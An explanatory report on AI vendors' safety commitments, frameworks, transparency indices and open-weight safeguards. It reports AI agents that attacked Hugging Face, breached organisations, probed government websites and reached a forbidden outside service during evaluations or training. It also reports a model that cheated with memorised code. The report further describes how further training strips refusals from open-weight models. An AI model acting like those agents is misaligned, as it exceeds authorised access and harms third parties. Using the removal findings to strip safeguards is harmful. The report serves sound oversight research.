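These scores measure public evidence of conduct. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate document from the company, which may still have kept the promise. Companies have the best excuse for not publishing details on weight security, because a detailed account of their defences could help someone steal the weights. Still, at least one company had published something acceptable on each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have said more at little risk.

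Public reporting is different because the companies had promised to publish, so a missing document means that they did not do so. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI received credit for reporting safety evaluations. This is the study's best evidence that signatories broke their commitments, though a company could argue that its main model was not powerful enough to be covered.

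The study's scores can also be too generous. The 92 per cent for provenance includes companies that passed automatically because they made no image or audio models. Among the eight that did, the average was 83.9 per cent. The study also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other behaviour contradicted it. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

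A high score also does not show that a company changed its behaviour because it had signed. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0 per cent and the September group 44.6. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already suited the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 for the other companies. Large companies that already employed safety teams may have had more to report.

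The commitments also took little account of how companies differ. Some signatories were supposed to protect model weights although they hardly built models. Meta scored zero on weight security, which matters less for a company that publishes its weights than for one like Anthropic that doesn't. Wang's team recommends separate commitments for different kinds of company, each stating what evidence would show compliance, followed by a public progress report after, for example, six months. The team also praises a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done on each, though a page like that gives only the company's version.

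### How much the safety frameworks promise

A company can keep a vague promise without doing much, so the wording of the frameworks matters as much as compliance with them. Stelling and colleagues divide their 65 criteria into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. A framework scores zero if it doesn't mention the subject and 100 per cent if it meets the highest standard, and wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

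Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, while Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18. The scores are low partly because the field is young, whereas the benchmark industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, have had decades to develop their rules. But a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 51 per cent, so most of the twelve could have improved their frameworks considerably by borrowing from one another.

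Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. A full definition combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. For instance, a vendor might accept no more than a one-in-100,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a thousand deaths. If its experts estimated the chance at one in 1,000, everyone could see that releasing the model would break its commitment.

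None of the frameworks specifies what probability of severe harm would be too high. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI sets a lower threshold for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, and states no risk tolerance for loss of control. Meta scored highest on this measure, with 22 per cent. That score combines several criteria, and Meta did much better on one of them, scoring 75 per cent for describing in words the outcomes it wants to prevent. Like the other companies, it doesn't explain how it chose its limits.

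The promises to stop are also incomplete. The four highest-scoring companies scored 50 per cent for their policies on halting development. OpenAI says it will halt further development at its Critical level if safeguards are inadequate, but does not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

Like the White House study, this one didn't observe what companies do, so a company can score well for a careful text it ignores, or lose marks because it writes little about its careful practices. xAI scored 75 per cent for its commitment to disclose risk information, but released its Grok 4 model without a model card after promising to share evaluation results. The researchers also disclose a possible conflict of interest, because their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

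### Promises that companies rewrote

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling's team was studying them, and both revisions removed specific promises. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. The final version, in August, said that xAI "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications and "may" notify law enforcement. It also dropped capability thresholds that were in the draft. Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber ability.

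Google DeepMind's older framework set one threshold at the point where AI made AI research substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. The newer framework refers to "historical rates" and gives no multiple. It also lets Google DeepMind consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may have made such changes because it learned that its first threshold was badly chosen, or may have simplified the document while improving its practice. However, neither company explained its changes clearly enough for an outsider to rule out a less favorable interpretation.

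Anthropic's revision went further and was better explained. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unilateral pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The reasoning is that a company that stops alone gives up its position without making the world much safer, because its rivals carry on. Anthropic's earlier policy already contained a form of this argument. It let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

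Stelling's team also cites an argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If a test result automatically stops a company's most valuable project, the people interpreting it are under pressure to find that the model passed. They might interpret it more honestly if the consequence were less drastic. This problem is real, but it is at least as good a reason to have someone outside the company interpret the result as it is to loosen the commitment.

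The argument about competitors is harder to answer. Suppose three companies have nearly equal models and each promises to pause only if it is well ahead. None of them is, so none has to pause, however dangerous the models become. A legal duty to pause could avoid this, at least within one country, because it would stop all three at once. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised that if it ever lowered its safeguards to match a competitor's, it would acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

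Anthropic's new policy replaces a promise of restraint with published roadmaps for safety work and regular risk reports. Outsiders have learned a good deal about the company's failures from these reports, but the information helps mainly if someone other than Anthropic can act on it.

### The pauses of 2026

Within months, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work anyway. In July, OpenAI found that a group of its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant for models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training environments for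 several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training reached an outside service it was not supposed to use. The company stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

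These decisions suggest that vendors will sometimes accept a serious cost for safety even when no law requires it. Delaying a flagship model is expensive, and Anthropic paused some of its work half a year after dropping its pledge.

These cases are weaker evidence that vendors keep promises. In each one, the company decided what to stop and for how long. OpenAI, for example, said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Most of the pauses also followed incidents, whereas a safety framework is supposed to stop a vendor before a dangerous model causes harm. The shelved release comes closest to this, because OpenAI acted on a test result.

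These pauses also did not test the promise Anthropic had withdrawn. A unilateral pledge is meant for a company that must pause for a long time while an untroubled rival overtakes it. Both companies were in trouble at about the same time, and neither faced that situation.

### How long the public waits to hear of an incident

How quickly a vendor discloses an incident after discovering it is a better measure of its transparency than how quickly it discovers the incident, which depends on how well it monitors its systems.

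The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days later, on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published independent findings the same day. Five weeks is defensible for a full investigation, but a vendor needs much less time to issue a first notice stating that an incident happened, whom it affected and whether it is over.

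Anthropic's record is harder to judge. The company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, with the earliest breach in April, Anadolu Agency reported. At least three months passed between that breach and the announcement. Only the date Anthropic first noticed the breach would show how much of that time went to detecting it and how much, if any, to delaying disclosure. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers is hard to judge for the same reason.

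In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. The Associated Press reported that the company paused training of its latest models within hours of that announcement. An affected agency or business may need to know long before the public does, because it may have passwords to change or records to check. A useful commitment would therefore set one deadline for telling those affected and another for telling the public. It would also require the vendor to publish the date of discovery, because without it a company can describe any delay as an investigation.

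### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after this run of incidents, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign. The administration presented the Accord as an alternative to regulation, and the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

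The one-page document describes four layers of control, which National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* sets out:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
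3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and ensures that the company acts on them.

Banks and listed companies have long used similar arrangements. A requirement to have someone independent test a company's controls will still make sense when today's tests are out of date, which is an advantage over detailed technical rules. It also addresses a weakness that Stelling and colleagues found in the frameworks. Only OpenAI and Naver scored well on having a board committee to oversee risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

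The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, or what the board committee must do about a serious finding. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor. Companies don't have to publish the audits, so the public may hear only that a company has passed.

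The Accord therefore repeats the main fault that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments, which gave the public no way to check whether companies had carried them out. It still improves on those commitments by requiring an outside assessment, even if the results stay private.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that on 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on the risks and opportunities of AI due in 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

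Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and announced deadlines. The White House listed SpaceX among the participants in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

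The dates make the Accord easier to check. On 1 January, an outsider will be able to ask whether Meta has hired an auditor, and the answer should be yes or no. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, and the boards may review compliance with standards that are only days old. Such an early review can confirm that the company has created the right teams and documents, but it can't show much about whether the controls work.

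The Accord itself suggests that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. National Law Review describes how Congress could do this by requiring controls, independent assessments and board oversight, while regulators set minimum standards for auditors' independence, methods and reports. Companies and evaluators would still work out most of the technical detail. This would keep much of the flexibility that defenders of voluntary measures value, but a company could no longer drop the commitment when a competitor pulled ahead.

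## Whether open developers disclose more about safety

Companies that signed the White House Accord don't have to publish their audits, so the public still depends on what each company chooses to disclose. Open developers score higher on transparency on average, in large part because of IBM and AI21 Labs. But they mainly disclose more about how they built their models, rather than about the dangers, even though a company that gives away its model seems to have little reason to hide how it tested it.

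### How the index scores a company

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on transparency since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks; and 36 cover how people obtain and use it. The researchers judge each company by a single flagship model.

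A company earns a point only for a specific disclosure. For the indicator on risk evaluation, it must have tested the model's risks before release and published the results at the same time as the model. Four of the 13 companies did so: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI.

Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 judgements. The companies could then correct or add to the record, and their changes raised the average score by almost ten points. A score therefore reflects both what a company had already made public and how much effort it put into answering.

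The mean score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and was the only company to give outsiders such as auditors access to its training data. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. According to Stanford HAI, neither disclosed anything about its training data, its model's risks or the steps it takes to reduce them.

### Why the mean fell from 58 to 40

The mean in 2024 was 58, but the drop does not necessarily mean that companies became more secretive, because the researchers changed both the questions and the companies. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from older ones and 55 were new. Some were also stricter. A company could once earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that disclosed the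 same information in both years could therefore lose points.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index in 2025 with an average score of 21.5. Without them, the overall average would have been about 49, so their arrival accounts for roughly half of the fall. The average also changed because five of the 14 companies from 2024 dropped out.

Of the nine companies that remained, seven scored lower and two, IBM and Writer, scored considerably higher. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, together losing more points than the other five companies whose scores fell.

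Still, some companies became less transparent. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and no change in the indicators can explain that. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74 per cent of the companies contacted in 2024 submitted a report, compared with 30 per cent in 2025. Transparency probably declined, but by less than the two averages suggest.

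The index's website presents the December 2025 edition as the current one, so the scores don't reflect anything that companies have disclosed in 2026.

### What open developers disclose

The five developers with open-weight flagships averaged 50 points, and the eight with closed-weight flagships averaged about 35. The open group also led in each of the three broad areas. But within the open group, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while the other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the closed group's average. The open group's median was DeepSeek's 32 points, which was also below the closed group's median.

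The comparison also depends on how the researchers classified Mistral. They counted it as closed because its flagship, Mistral Medium 3, was available only through an API, although the company has published the weights of many other models. If Mistral had counted as open, the gap between the groups would have shrunk from 15 points to about seven.

The index may, however, understate what openness can achieve, because it covers only companies. It leaves out Apertus, OLMo and other fully open models from universities and nonprofits, whose developers publish far more than most vendors do.

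Scores on individual topics are more informative about safety than the total score. The table shows the average share of points each group earned on five of these topics.

| Topic | Five open developers | Only Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta | Eight closed developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model information:** size, architecture, and any models it derives from | 80% | 75% | 13% |
| **Data properties:** amount, languages and subject matter of the training data | 32% | 20% | 5% |
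| **Risks:** which dangers the company considered, how it tested for them and who else did | 40% | 13% | 28% |
| **Mitigations:** which safeguards it trained into the model, and how well they work | 32% | 7% | 40% |
| **Monitoring after release:** incident reports, rewards for finding flaws, protection for researchers | 40% | 10% | 45% |

Open developers' lead is by far the largest on basic information about the model. They lose little by disclosing much of this, because anyone who downloads the weights can work out the model's size and architecture anyway. Their lead on risks depends entirely on IBM and AI21 Labs, and they trail the closed group on the last two topics.

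The comparison on mitigations is slightly unfair to open developers, since one of its five indicators covers how the company prevents theft of its weights. The comparison on monitoring is fairer. An open-weight vendor can't watch private copies of its model, but it can still reward people who report flaws, promise not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith, and publish the incidents it hears about. DeepSeek and Alibaba earned no points on monitoring.

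Closed developers also leave gaps in what they disclose. None of the 13 companies disclosed how much a model's training data overlapped with its capability tests, and only IBM published what outsiders would need to repeat its risk evaluation. Readers have to take most of the other companies' safety results on trust, whether or not the weights are public.

### Customers, size and country

Who a company sells to predicts its score much better than its release policy does. Wan and colleagues class AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer as focused on selling to other businesses. These four averaged 68 points, while the other nine, which sell to consumers or to both groups, averaged 29.

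Openness makes almost no difference among those nine. The three open developers averaged 30 and the six closed ones 28. Among the four that focus on businesses, the two open developers averaged 81 and the two closed ones 56. That gap is large, but with so few companies, IBM alone could account for most of it.

A plausible reason for the pattern is commercial. A bank that buys a model may need documents to show its lawyers and regulators, so a vendor that serves banks has to prepare them. But business customers don't always have this effect. One company that declined to take part in the index said this type of transparency was inappropriate for companies focused on businesses.

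Company size explains less of the difference in scores. The three highest scorers were IBM, a very large company, and AI21 Labs and Writer, which are much smaller. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle, between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. The same five did much better in the study of the 2023 White House commitments, which covered more of the safety work that large companies tend to do.

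The American companies averaged 43 points and the others about 36, although the two lowest scorers were both American. The difference comes from the indicators on model use and company accountability.

Whether a company wrote its own report also seems to matter. The seven that did averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the six whose reports the researchers compiled. IBM, AI21 Labs and Meta wrote theirs, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Companies that already disclose more may be more willing to take part, but writing a report also lets a company disclose things it had never published. For instance, eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect model weights, some of them because the researchers asked.

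Thirteen companies are too few to fully separate these influences, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored about the same as closed companies with similar customers.

### Safety documentation for open-weight models

An open-weight model needs some safety measures that a hosted model doesn't, because people can alter their copies. The index has few questions about these measures. Casper and colleagues looked for them in the technical reports and model cards of ten model families. Among organisations that had released a model in 2025, they took the ten with the most Hugging Face downloads as of 15 October that year and chose the most downloaded family from each.

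They searched the documents for five kinds of measure:

- **Safety-related data curation**, such as removing dangerous material before training, appears in the documents for six families. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 have one to three sentences on it. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 have a paragraph, and IBM's Granite 3.3 has a whole section.
- **Tampering tests** appear only for gpt-oss. OpenAI wrote a separate paper about them.
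- **Tamper-resistant training**, meant to make the safeguards harder to remove, appears in none.
- **Staged release** appears in none.
- **Provenance methods**, which help people identify a model and trace the altered versions that descend from it, appear in none.

The documents for DeepSeek-R1, Z.AI's GLM-4.5, LG's EXAONE-Deep and Llada-8B mention none of the five.

A developer may have used a measure without writing about it, so these results don't prove it did nothing. Casper and colleagues suggest the gaps could also mean that developers aren't using the methods or that effective methods don't exist yet. The last explanation is quite likely for tamper-resistant training, which is still an open research problem. It is a poor excuse for not reporting on staged release, because giving testers early access requires no new technology.

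The survey also records only how much a developer wrote about a measure, not how well the measure works, and Casper and colleagues say they did not intend it as a scorecard. Some of the passages on data curation describe a late stage of training, not the removal of dangerous material from the main dataset, though that removal may protect a downloaded model better. The survey leaves out filters that developers release alongside a model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, because anyone running the model can switch them off.

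IBM's score of 95 on the transparency index was also for Granite 3.3. IBM disclosed almost everything that Wan and colleagues asked about, but its documentation for the model omits four of the five measures Casper and colleagues looked for. Only OpenAI, which keeps its most capable models closed, reported tampering tests. It already reported safety results for its hosted models, so a company's habits of safety reporting may matter more than its commitment to openness.

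Documentation is even thinner for image and video models. Casper and colleagues checked the documents for six models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of people). Only the documents for Black Forest Labs' FLUX and Alibaba's Wan 2.x mention safety-related data curation, in one to three sentences each, and none of the six models' documents mention any of the other measures. People have already used open image models to make sexual images of children.

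### Why the AI Safety Index ranks open developers lower

Open developers score much worse on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts each graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence from the institute that was collected up to 3 June 2026 and organised under 37 indicators. The institute then averaged the grades. Information sharing is the area closest to transparency.

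| Company | Information sharing, 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Transparency index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | B+ | C+ | 46 |
| **OpenAI** | B− | C | 35 |
| **Google DeepMind** | B− | C | 41 (as Google) |
| **Meta** | D+ | D+ | 31 |
| **Z.AI** | D | D− | Not scored |
| **Alibaba** | D | D− | 26 |
| **xAI** | D | F | 14 |
| **DeepSeek** | D− | F | 32 |
| **Mistral** | D− | F | 18 |

Meta, Z.AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral are the five companies here best known for open weights. They average about a D for information sharing, compared with about a C+ for the other four.

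The two indices give different results for open developers partly because they cover different companies. IBM and AI21 Labs raise open developers' average on the transparency index but are not among the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. Of the eight companies on both indices, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score highest on each. Open developers would probably have looked better on the AI Safety Index if it had included IBM.

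The questions also differ, as none of the Future of Life Institute's ten information-sharing indicators concerns training data, computing power or weights. Two cover the instructions companies give their models, and two cover serious incidents and extreme risks. Five concern voluntary initiatives, including the Seoul commitments, the EU code of practice and the institute's own survey. The last concerns the company's position on AI safety regulation. DeepSeek can earn points from Wan and colleagues by publishing a model's weights and architecture, but this does not improve its score on any of these ten indicators.

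Some of the ten indicators are better suited to closed vendors. One is whether a company publishes its system prompt, the standing instructions it places before a user's conversation. This matters a great deal for a hosted chatbot, but people who download a model can write their own. Other indicators measure something other than disclosure. For example, endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence shows what a company thinks about AI policy, but not how it tested a model.

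The grades also depend on how much weight each expert on the panel chose to give each indicator. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a D reflects broad agreement or a compromise between a C and an F. The institute exists to reduce large-scale risks, and it made existential safety one of the six areas although leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. Someone more concerned with privacy or competition would choose other indicators and might rank the companies differently.

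The grades are also out of date. The reviewers advised Z.AI and DeepSeek to publish full safety frameworks, and both companies have since published documents that should improve their safety framework grades next time, if the reviewers find them substantial. Their information-sharing grades may change less, because a framework describes what a company intends to do, and the public would still need to see test results and incident reports.

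### Test results from Chinese developers

Three of the five open-weight companies in the AI Safety Index are Chinese, so their low grades could reflect the country they work in as much as their openness. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, looked for published safety results from nine large Chinese developers in a study that Reuters reported on in October 2026. According to the Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, 31 of the 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to that specific model. Only nine models had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

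SemiAnalysis counted results on matters such as harmful output, privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities, but not general claims that a company had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe. This rule is sensible because such claims contain nothing a reader can check.

However, the way SemiAnalysis counted models makes the percentage look worse. Arab48 (2026), an Arabic news site, explains that the total included 116 research models as well as 741 meant for products, and that a result for a main model did not count for its other sizes and versions. If a company released one model in eight sizes and published a thorough safety test of only the largest, seven of its eight releases would count as having no result. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies, because companies name and divide their models differently.

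The study also measured only what companies published, and Baptista notes in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* that they may have tested their models privately. There is evidence that at least some Chinese models are tested. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes evaluations by CAICT, a Chinese research institute, which covered 15 models from three companies in July 2025. CAICT found serious risks in some of its tests but anonymised most of the results it reported, so the public can't match those results to a company.

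Chinese regulation may help explain why Chinese developers publish so few safety test results. SemiAnalysis found that binding rules in China mainly cover applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess or publish the risks of a model's capabilities. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that leading Chinese companies tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that the authorities concentrate on information security and content. A company that tests mainly to satisfy a regulator has little reason to publish more than the regulator requires. Several people who spoke to Asia Society also argued that American chip restrictions leave Chinese companies with less computing power for safety tests.

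The study gave no comparable data for the United States, so the 3.6 per cent figure doesn't show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones. The figure is also weak evidence about openness, because the nine companies release both open and closed models and the reported totals combine them.

SemiAnalysis recorded whether each model's weights were available, so it could compare open and closed models from the same company, such as Alibaba's open models and its closed ones of similar capability and age. That would hold the company and the country constant, which the transparency index and the AI Safety Index can't do because they give each company a single score or grade.

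## Whether safeguards survive the release of weights

SemiAnalysis counted the safety results that developers publish, but even a thorough result may not hold for a downloaded copy that someone has altered. The protection an open-weight vendor can promise depends on which safeguards stay with the model after download and how hard they are to remove.

### Filters, refusals and missing knowledge

Filters, account monitoring and identity checks sit outside the model, so they don't apply to downloaded copies. Vendors train other safeguards into the weights, which carry them into every copy. The most common is refusal, where the model has learned to decline requests it could answer. Researchers have also tried unlearning, which aims to suppress a model's knowledge of a subject after it has learned it. A vendor can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never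 learns it.

A model's refusals are easy to undo with further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier explanation that late training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model keeps, and that a little more training can bring them back. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI further trained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, the model's refusals of unsafe requests fell to almost zero while it kept its general abilities.

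Methods designed to resist tampering have done little better. According to O'Brien's team, attackers could consistently undo the existing ones within several hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. Users can also remove a safeguard by accident. When the team trained its protected models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might train a model on its own files, the suppression methods quickly stopped working.

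Casper and colleagues conclude that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a vendor can only hope to make removing them difficult. A safeguard is therefore best measured by the money, skill and data needed to remove it. The difficulty for an average user matters less than the difficulty for the most capable person willing to share the altered copy.

### Training a model without the dangerous text

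O'Brien's team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, tested whether filtering the training data makes safeguards harder to remove. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The models had the same design and amount of training, but only some learned from filtered data.

The filter worked in two stages. Software first searched every document for terms associated with biological threats and passed those containing fewer than two such terms. This cleared about 92 per cent of the main dataset with little computing. A small language model then classified each remaining document as dangerous or ordinary biology, using an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computing needed to train the main model. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word search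 had flagged, including many harmless ones.

To measure the effect without using real weapons knowledge, the researchers asked the models harmless questions about related laboratory techniques and biology. A model could score 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also added a version that did not show the options side by side.

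On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects and common-sense reasoning did not fall. The team then tried to teach them the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted substantially, withstanding more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing methods.

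This is the strongest evidence so far that a safeguard can survive the release of a model's weights, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. An attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more. They expect good training material to be the scarcer resource, because the harmless dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost would deter a lone amateur more than a government laboratory. Nobody yet knows how much material an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

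Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it. Suppression methods helped here, so the two kinds of safeguard complement each other, but no combination withstood further training and supplied documents when both were used together. The researchers reply that someone who can find the right document could read it without a model. This is reasonable for simple facts, but a capable model could still help a novice understand the document.

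The researchers tried to strengthen the safeguard by teaching the models false biology. This failed, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the real questions. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing.

Their models were also small, less capable than comparable open models, and not trained to hold a conversation. Casper and colleagues note that larger models may learn more from fewer examples and so need more thorough filtering. The experiment shows that the method can work, but not that it would work in a frontier model.

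### OpenAI's contrary result

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss but found no clear benefit. It reused filters from an earlier model to remove hazardous material, especially on biological security, and roughly halved the amount of text it took from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but after they trained both models to stop refusing requests, the two scored about the same.

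The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's comparison mainly tests the effect of removing half of the relevant papers. The same fact may appear in dozens of papers, so a large model can learn it from the half that remain. O'Brien's team, by contrast, tried to remove nearly every document on the subject. Casper and colleagues infer that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how a developer does it, and complain that model cards rarely give enough detail to compare methods.

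Wallace and colleagues suggest that their result may be partly reassuring, because if the extra biology text made so little difference, an attacker may gain little by adding it back. However, they also list restoring filtered documents among the untried methods that might have made gpt-oss more dangerous.

A vendor that says it filtered its training data has not shown that the model lacks the knowledge the filtering was meant to exclude. To show this, it would have to report what it removed and test whether further training restores any related ability.

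### Why cyber skills are harder to remove

Filtering training data suits biological threats because the relevant knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and a model can do most other work without them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is much less effective against general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, because a model can learn these without any particular document. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate.

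Cyber skills overlap with ordinary programming because attacking a program and repairing it both require understanding the code and noticing where it could fail. A filter that removed everything useful to an attacker from the training data would also remove bug reports, security manuals and much normal code. The model would then be worse at programming, which few vendors would accept. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate such closely connected skills.

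Tests of gpt-oss suggest that it would be difficult to separate a model's hacking ability from its general ability. When Wallace's team trained the model on hacking challenges, it hardly improved. Most of its failures came from poor general skills, such as managing time and using tools, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. A vendor that fixes those weaknesses to improve a model for office work is likely to make it better at hacking too.

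The security company Irregular later tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3 on open-source code in which researchers had planted flaws. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful attempts Irregular examined. Memory would help less against unfamiliar software, but the remembered code was ordinary public code, which no maker of a coding model could leave out of its training data.

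### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would defeat the model's refusals and asked how dangerous it could then become. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two main questions: whether someone could train the larger model to reach the company's High level for biological and chemical risks or for cyber risks, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

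Wallace and colleagues simulated a skilled attacker who had good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing, then trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. The biology version could search the web. They did not test OpenAI's third risk area, AI systems that improve themselves, because the company thought gpt-oss was far from the threshold.

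They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already rated below High.

The biology results show that the refusals alone would have offered little protection. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the altered model scored above the estimated level of human experts. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. It was generally the most capable of the open models, but often by a small margin. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with web access.

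In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace's team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts may be practical against a private copy of a program, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

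OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area. The company also found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, although they accept that the release may have slightly increased openly available biological capability.

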